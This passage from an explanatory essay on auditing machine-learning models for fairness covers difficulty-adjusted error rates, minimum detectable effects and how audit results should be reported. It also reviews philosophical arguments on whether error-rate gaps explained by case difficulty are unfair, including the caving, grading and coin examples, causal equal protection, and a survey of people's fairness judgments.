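The diagnosis was correct in all 144 cases in the first three rows. When both problems were present, it could identify only one. When the researchers gave it unrelated columns, it missed the model's bias every time, with no warning that it had failed. The perfect score also depended on comparing each cohort with an otherwise identical one without the planted bias, which auditors working with real patient data don't have.

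The significance tests failed in a similar way when groups were small. Roy and colleagues measured each gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 people with the disease, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The gap by access to food averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16 diseases. The gap by race was larger, averaging 27 points, but was significant for only 11 diseases because the smallest racial group had only about nine people with the disease.

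The researchers call the smallest gap that a test would find 80% of the time the minimum detectable effect:

$$\text{MDE} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of positives in the smallest group and $p$ is an assumed rate of 30%. Dividing each gap by this figure predicted much better which gaps would be significant. But it is only a rough guide, since several gaps below their own minimum were significant for all 16 diseases. One reason may be that the tests pooled three cohorts, while the minimum used the size of one.

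Two other parts of the audit gave misleading results. Recalibrating the scores for each group improved calibration in 33 of 48 cohorts but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19, so better calibration is not evidence of more equal error rates. An alarm for growing gaps detected 40 of 48 planted changes. All 27 of its false alarms came from one of the three sets of random cohorts, and seven of its eight misses came from another, so a threshold that suits one population may not suit another. All of these figures come from artificial data, so they are better evidence of the audit's weaknesses than of how often those weaknesses matter in hospitals.

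### What an audit should report

Readers need to see the raw rates and counts next to an adjusted gap to judge it. The main table for the hidden-gap example could look like the one below, which uses a reference mix of 60% easy examples. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and don't account for error in the difficulty scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
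| Raw error rate | 20% ± 2.5 | 20% ± 2.5 |
| Error rate on easy examples | 5% ± 2.1 (400 examples) | 12% ± 2.3 (800 examples) |
| Error rate on hard examples | 30% ± 3.7 (600 examples) | 52% ± 6.9 (200 examples) |
| Standardised error rate | 15% ± 1.9 | 28% ± 3.1 |
| Effective sample size | 857 | 800 |

The raw rates come first because they show how often the model makes mistakes on each group. The auditor should report false positive and false negative rates the same way if the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Below the table, the auditor should state where the difficulty scores came from, whether the audited model was used to produce them, and who chose the reference mix and when. Readers also need the results under the other difficulty measures, the outcome of the planted-bias test, and an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each group.

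Roy and colleagues recommend reporting, with every result, the smallest gap the audit could detect and any columns it assumed to be stand-ins for group membership. The audit can then replace "no significant gap" with a more useful statement, such as "no gap larger than 33 points". If a control could itself result from unequal treatment, as exposure can, the audit should report the gap with and without that control and say who could change the condition.

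## Whether a gap explained by difficulty is unfair

In the equal-treatment example, the model gets 10% of group A's cases wrong and 20% of group B's, but only because more of B's cases are hard. Suppose an audit of a real model finds the same pattern and passes every check. Someone defending the model could argue:

1. Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
2. Cases of equal difficulty are alike in the way that matters.
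3. The gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of easy and hard cases.
4. So the gap is no evidence that the model treats anyone unfairly.

The conclusion applies only to the model. A hospital could still use the results unfairly, and a society could unfairly leave one group with more of the illnesses that are hard to diagnose. Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, and most of the disagreement is about what makes two cases alike.

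### Alike in fact or alike on the evidence

One view is that two people are alike if they have the same true label. Two healthy patients are then alike even if one has a clear X-ray and the other a confusing one, so healthy people in every group should face the same false positive rate.

Long argues against this with the example of a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, but they can measure strides. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, and the organisers exclude everyone with a stride of at least 160. Men are taller on average, so the rule might wrongly exclude 50% of the men who are short enough (40 of 80) but only 20% of the women who are (20 of 100). To make these rates equal, the organisers would need a stricter cut-off for women or a more lenient one for men. Some women would then stay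 behind while men who were just as likely to be too tall went.

For Long, a fair procedure is one with the right thresholds. In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing, a wrong exclusion does harm $c_{FP}$ and a wrong inclusion does harm $c_{FN}$. The organisers then do the least expected harm if they exclude everyone whose chance of being too tall is above

$$\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

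If taking someone too tall is four times as bad as leaving someone behind needlessly, the threshold is 20%. People should face the same threshold if each error is equally bad for all of them. If errors are worse for one group, it may deserve a different threshold, and Long thinks this might be true of Black defendants and detention before trial. Whether a group deserves a different threshold depends on how much harm each error does, not on the groups' base rates or false positive rates.

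A miscalibrated score has the same effect as an unfair threshold. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. Black defendants with that score then have a 40% chance of needless detention, compared with 20% for white defendants. Long therefore considers calibration necessary for fairness once the thresholds are right, though not sufficient, because a calibrated score can still be needlessly inaccurate.

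In Long's second example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

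Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that the A students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a difference in rates gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can cite it as grounds for a complaint of unfairness, and the difference alone doesn't make the procedure unfair.

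The numbers in this example also imply that the sections differ in difficulty. If one marking scheme gives Bs to 10% of the A papers in one section and 40% in the other, then, apart from chance, section 2's A papers must look more like B papers. Filbert's section has more of these hard cases, and his paper is probably one of them. The teacher can't treat it like a clear A paper without knowing what it truly deserves.

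Long uses a lottery to explain why equal false positive rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers knew that 50 men and 100 women were short enough, but had only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of these 150 people a 20% chance of missing the trip, so it would tend to exclude equal shares of these men and women. Equal false positive rates would produce the same pattern, but the organisers in the original example don't know who is short enough. They can get that pattern only by treating people differently even when they have the same stride.

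Equal false positive rates can also hurt the group they seem to protect. If officials used COMPAS scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising the rates would mean requiring a higher score from Black defendants.

### Coins in two rooms

The impossibility results behind the COMPAS dispute depend on unequal base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ between groups under a perfectly fair procedure even when the base rates are the same. The argument is a thought experiment with four steps:

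1. Each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads.
2. Each person then goes to room A or room B, also at random.
3. An algorithm reads the label and uses it as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.
4. Everyone flips their coin.

Nothing about this seems unfair to the people in either room. The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and makes the best possible predictions. But chance could put 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125 in room A, and ten people with 0.6 coins and ten with 0.4 coins in room B. If the flips match the labels exactly, the results are:

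| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness that researchers have discussed. The algorithm violates ten of them and satisfies only calibration within each group. If the algorithm is fair, none of those ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

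The gap comes entirely from difficulty. The best possible prediction is wrong 40% of the time for every coin in room B, but only 25% or 12.5% of the time for the coins in room A. The excess error is therefore zero in both rooms. An auditor couldn't have found this out by matching pairs of equally difficult coins across the two rooms, because there are none.

One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't show that any particular gap in a real audit is fair. Hedden acknowledges that race and sex, unlike the rooms in his example, have been bases of oppression and that they influence both people's behaviour and the features an algorithm uses.

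Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, think these missing facts matter. They agree the coin algorithm does no injustice, because the gap is a statistical accident with nothing at stake. But they think the gap would start to seem unfair if the flips brought benefits and burdens and the same people kept losing, especially in an unjust society. Under their principle, a model is just only if nobody can improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

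This principle supports part of the argument from difficulty, because Lazar and Stone count a gap as less unjust if it comes only from infra-marginality. But unlike equal excess error, it requires developers to accept a small loss for the advantaged group if that would bring a large gain for the disadvantaged one.

### When equal difficulty is not enough

Long's and Hedden's examples compare people with the same evidence or the same risk, which is stricter than comparing people with the same difficulty. With a threshold of 50%, someone at 30% risk and someone at 70% risk are equally hard to classify, since the best decision about each is wrong 30% of the time. But errors about the first person are all missed positives, while errors about the second are all false alarms. If one group's hard cases are mostly at 30% risk and the other's are mostly at 70%, the groups' error rates could match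 at every level of difficulty even though nearly all the false alarms were in the second group. The second premise is therefore safer if the auditor also compares people at equal risk. That premise also assumes that an error does equal harm in each group.

Some philosophers still think that people with the same true outcome are alike, whatever the evidence about them. Sune Holm defends equal error rates with John Broome's theory of fairness, in which people with equal claims to something indivisible, such as a kidney, should have equal chances of getting it. Castro objects in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) that a group's false positive rate is not any one member's chance of a false positive. A program normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so each person's chance of an error is practically 0 or 1. The group's rate lies in between and may not match any member's chance.

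Castro keeps Broome's theory but, instead of requiring equal rates, asks what would have happened under other circumstances. A kidney lottery is fair if none of the losers would have won by having friends at the hospital. In Castro's invented law school, a program uses only applicants' college grades and a test score to predict their first-year average, and admits those predicted to get at least 3.7. It predicts 3.8 for a white man with a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150, and admits him. A Black woman is just as capable and hard-working, but racism and sexism have lowered her college average to 3.0 and her test score to 145. The program predicts 3.5 for her and rejects her.

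If a place should depend only on ability and hard work, the program is unfair even though it isn't given applicants' race or sex. An audit that compared applicants with the same grades and test scores would find nothing wrong.

Castro is also concerned with how easily an error could have gone the other way. Suppose two admissions methods are equally accurate for every group. One uses applicants' two best test scores out of three, and the other uses their parents' education. The first method's errors are mostly random, but the second would reject the same capable students almost however well they performed. Error rates from a single round of admissions would not distinguish the two methods, with or without an adjustment for difficulty.

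### Whether group membership caused the difficulty

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) turns a test like Castro's into a general principle. It proposes that nobody should face a greater risk of being misclassified because of a protected characteristic such as race or gender. It defines a person's risk as the probability of an error given the best available knowledge of how the system treats people like them.

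Two groups can have equal error rates even when members of one group face a higher risk of error. In one of the paper's examples, jurors convict Black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones, while prosecutors bring many Black people to trial with little evidence against them. Many of those people are clearly innocent, and their acquittals can lower the false conviction rate for innocent Black defendants until it matches the rate for white ones. Each Black defendant still faces a higher risk of conviction because of race. As in the hidden-gap example, the equal rates hide a bias that comparing defendants with equally strong evidence against them would reveal.

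Adjustment can also hide a greater risk, but the following example suggests that it doesn't always. Suppose an algorithm labels young people dangerous more often than older people. In a country where most recent immigrants are Muslim, Muslims may be younger on average than Christians, so the algorithm wrongly labels a larger share of them. But being Muslim didn't make them younger, so a Muslim who was wrongly labelled would have been the same age and received the same label if they had been Christian.

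Now suppose that the algorithm uses income instead, and that employers discriminate against a minority. Its members earn less as a result, so the algorithm wrongly labels more of them dangerous. Comparing people with the same income would hide the effect of the discrimination. The paper's rule is to hold a trait fixed only if the protected characteristic doesn't affect it.

This rule limits the second premise. If members of one religion are older because of when their families immigrated, and older patients' X-rays are harder to read, an auditor may compare patients of the same age. But when a photographer sets the lights for pale skin, skin colour affects a photo's exposure, so the auditor shouldn't hold exposure fixed.

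The rule treats evidence differently when the outcome itself produces it. Suppose poverty makes pneumonia more common in one group, but the disease looks the same on everyone's X-ray. Group membership then affects who gets pneumonia, but not the risk of a false alarm for people who don't have it, so the detector doesn't violate the principle. It would if poverty also caused harmless scars that looked like pneumonia. The paper's example is a bullet that links a defendant to a crime. If innocent people in violent neighbourhoods own guns more often, a court can reduce their extra risk of a false conviction by giving that evidence less weight.

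The principle may be too strict in some cases. If a disease were harder to detect in women's bodies than in men's, being female would cause a higher risk of a missed diagnosis. Under the principle, the test would then be unfair even if no better test were possible, and it's hard to say what anyone had done wrong. Applying the principle also requires the auditor to know what causes what.

### Whether the explanation removes the evidence

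The third premise often fails on real data. Over half of the false positive gap among COMPAS defendants remained in the more reliable matched comparisons. The gap in speech recognition also persisted when speakers said the same words.

Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that meeting a statistical criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but can be evidence of it. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an enemy can frame an innocent person. How much a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true.

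In the equal-treatment example, even a fair model would produce a gap of ten points, so finding that gap is hardly evidence of bias. If the gap were 15 points, the mix of cases would leave five unexplained. Philosophers call a fact like the mix of cases an undercutting defeater, because it takes away the force of the evidence. If the auditor then learns that the difficulty scores came from models with the same weakness as the audited one, the raw gap counts as evidence again.

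Fleisher's criticism extends to calibration, which Long and Hedden are both inclined to keep. In one counterexample, a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Treatment is cheap and lead can poison children, so the city's algorithm gives every house the top score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores therefore aren't calibrated by group, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden judges predictions and decisions separately, so a defender of calibration could answer that treating every house is a fair decision based on bad predictions.

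An unfair system can also have equal error rates. Fleisher describes an admissions algorithm that assesses white applicants accurately and picks Black applicants at random. By chance, it might make errors at the same rate for both groups. Fleisher adds that such counterexamples still apply to Beigang's matched versions of the criteria.

Fleisher disagrees with Long about COMPAS. Fleisher thinks the higher false positive rate for Black defendants is strong evidence of unfairness that can outweigh the evidence from calibration, because needless imprisonment is such a serious harm. Fleisher expects a fair justice system to produce roughly equal false positive rates. This assumes more than equal base rates, since the rooms in Hedden's example have equal base rates but different false positive rates. Black and white defendants would also need to have similar distributions of risk, and the evidence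 about both groups would need to be equally good.

Both warn against forcing the rates to match. A developer could give COMPAS equal false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores until enough of them were wrongly labelled high-risk, but that wouldn't help any Black defendants. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence of injustice without changing the injustice.

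### Burden, history and the choice of inputs

**The burden of errors** remains even if the argument from difficulty succeeds, because group B still has twice as many errors per person as group A. Defenders of the argument acknowledge the harm but deny that it shows unequal treatment, and they propose dealing with it in other ways. Long accepts that needless detention may do more damage in a community where it is already common, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining its members.

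Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city doesn't have to drop the charge if the government can cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a hospital could keep its model and pay for second opinions in the group with more hard cases. But Hedden concedes that the people who design an algorithm often can't change anything else, and that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm. People who use the model can therefore rebut the claim that it is biased, but they are still responsible for acting on the gap.

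**Past injustice** may be the reason one group has more hard cases. Hedden answers that the unfairness then lies in society's background conditions, and the best remedy may be to change those. *Causal Equal Protection* sees some merit in this, since it isn't obvious that a person who earns less because of discrimination should complain to the algorithm's designers. But it argues that the designers shouldn't ignore the discrimination either, because an algorithm that relies on income adds to the harm. Lazar and Stone likewise consider poor performance worse when its cause is objectionable.

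The defenders' answer is most convincing when the designers did not cause the difficulty and cannot reduce it. It is much weaker when a hospital has kept poor records on one group for years and then uses those records to explain why its model performs poorly on that group.

**The choice of inputs** is the hardest objection to answer, because designers can change how hard the examples are by choosing different inputs. Better records could have halved the errors in the sparsely documented group, even though the model had no excess error. Long distinguishes two demands of fairness: a procedure should impose as little risk as possible, and it should impose risks proportionally. A calibrated score meets the second demand, but people can still complain that a more accurate score would have exposed them to less risk.

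Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, argues for collecting more data when lenders, employers and colleges rely on uncertain predictions. Groups with lower average outcomes typically have higher false negative rates, so these institutions turn away a larger share of those groups' qualified members. Removing demographic variables from the data doesn't correct this, and Reich examines how acquiring more data could broaden access instead.

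Collecting new data costs money and may invade people's privacy, so a designer who has considered these drawbacks can reasonably decide not to collect everything. But this doesn't show that the errors were unavoidable. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. The images may be harder to analyse, but a company that could have bought better cameras shares responsibility for the errors.

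### A survey of people's judgments

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people accept gaps like these. They asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions gave a different combination of two facts:

- **Separate accuracy:** how accurate a model is when developers train it on one race alone. The two models were equally accurate, or ten points apart in either direction, or the question didn't say.
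- **Training data:** whether there were equal amounts of data for both races, or three or 20 times as much for Race A, or the question didn't say.

Participants then rated the fairness of three possible models for use on both races, from 1 to 7. If the separate models were right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B, the choices were:

| Model | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher accuracy | 88% | 88% |
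| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Same gap as the separate models | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to the models that treated the races equally. When the question didn't mention separate accuracy, they rated the model that equalised at the higher level as fairest. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the model that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead over the model that equalised at the average was significant, while its lead over the one that equalised at the higher level was weaker and didn't reach the usual standard of significance.

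The amount of training data also affected the fairness ratings. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, no model was rated significantly fairer than the others. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, the model that kept the gap was rated significantly fairer in three of four comparisons.

Tong and colleagues think participants were reasoning about causes. If the race with more data also has the higher accuracy, a shortage of data could explain the other race's worse results, and developers could collect more. A shortage of data can't explain lower accuracy for the race with more data, so that race's cases are probably harder. The researchers conclude that people accept a gap more readily when they attribute it to the task than when they attribute it to unbalanced data collection.

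The ratings fit this explanation but don't establish it. They differ significantly in one condition but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test between the two conditions would give. The significance levels are also approximate, because the researchers used a test meant for independent groups even though each participant answered every question.

Participants also tended to prefer the model with 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B to one with 88% for both, which is strange because the second model is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged any change against the separate models' accuracy. Some participants may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for both. Either way, the result is poor support for leaving an avoidable gap in place. The separate models' accuracy is also only a rough guide to how hard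 each race's cases are.

The participants were not typical of the public. Tong and colleagues recruited them from a university's computer science mailing lists, student residences and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started the survey, they kept the 85 who finished and passed checks for attention and consistency. These 85 had a mean age of 30, and most rated their knowledge of machine learning as above average. Patients with cancer might judge differently, particularly those in the group with more missed diagnoses.

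### Which rates to use

The right figure depends on what the audit is for.

| Purpose of the audit | Rates to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning second opinions, appeals or compensation | Raw | The cost depends on how many people the errors affect |
| Choosing the model that makes fewer errors on group B | Raw, on the same test cases | Both models face the same mix of difficulty |
| Testing whether a model treats like cases alike | Adjusted, with each stratum | The raw rate also reflects the mix |
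| Comparing a model's performance at two hospitals | Adjusted | The patients may differ in difficulty |
| Deciding whether to use a model at all | Both | A model can treat like cases alike and still do too much harm |
| Deciding whether to collect better inputs | Both, with the lowest achievable error | The auditor needs to know how many errors new inputs could prevent |
| Investigating a claim of discrimination | Both, with a reason for each control | A control can remove a legitimate difference or hide an unfair one |

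Relying on raw error rates alone is especially risky in the last case. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, criticise a proposal from economics to assess disparate impact by comparing majority and minority error rates. They argue that, because of infra-marginality, this method directly conflicts with legal understandings of discrimination. But adjusted rates alone can mislead too, as an adjustment for schooling would have in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Before adjusting for a diploma, an arrest record or a blurred photograph, an investigator therefore has to justify treating it as a legitimate reason for a difference.
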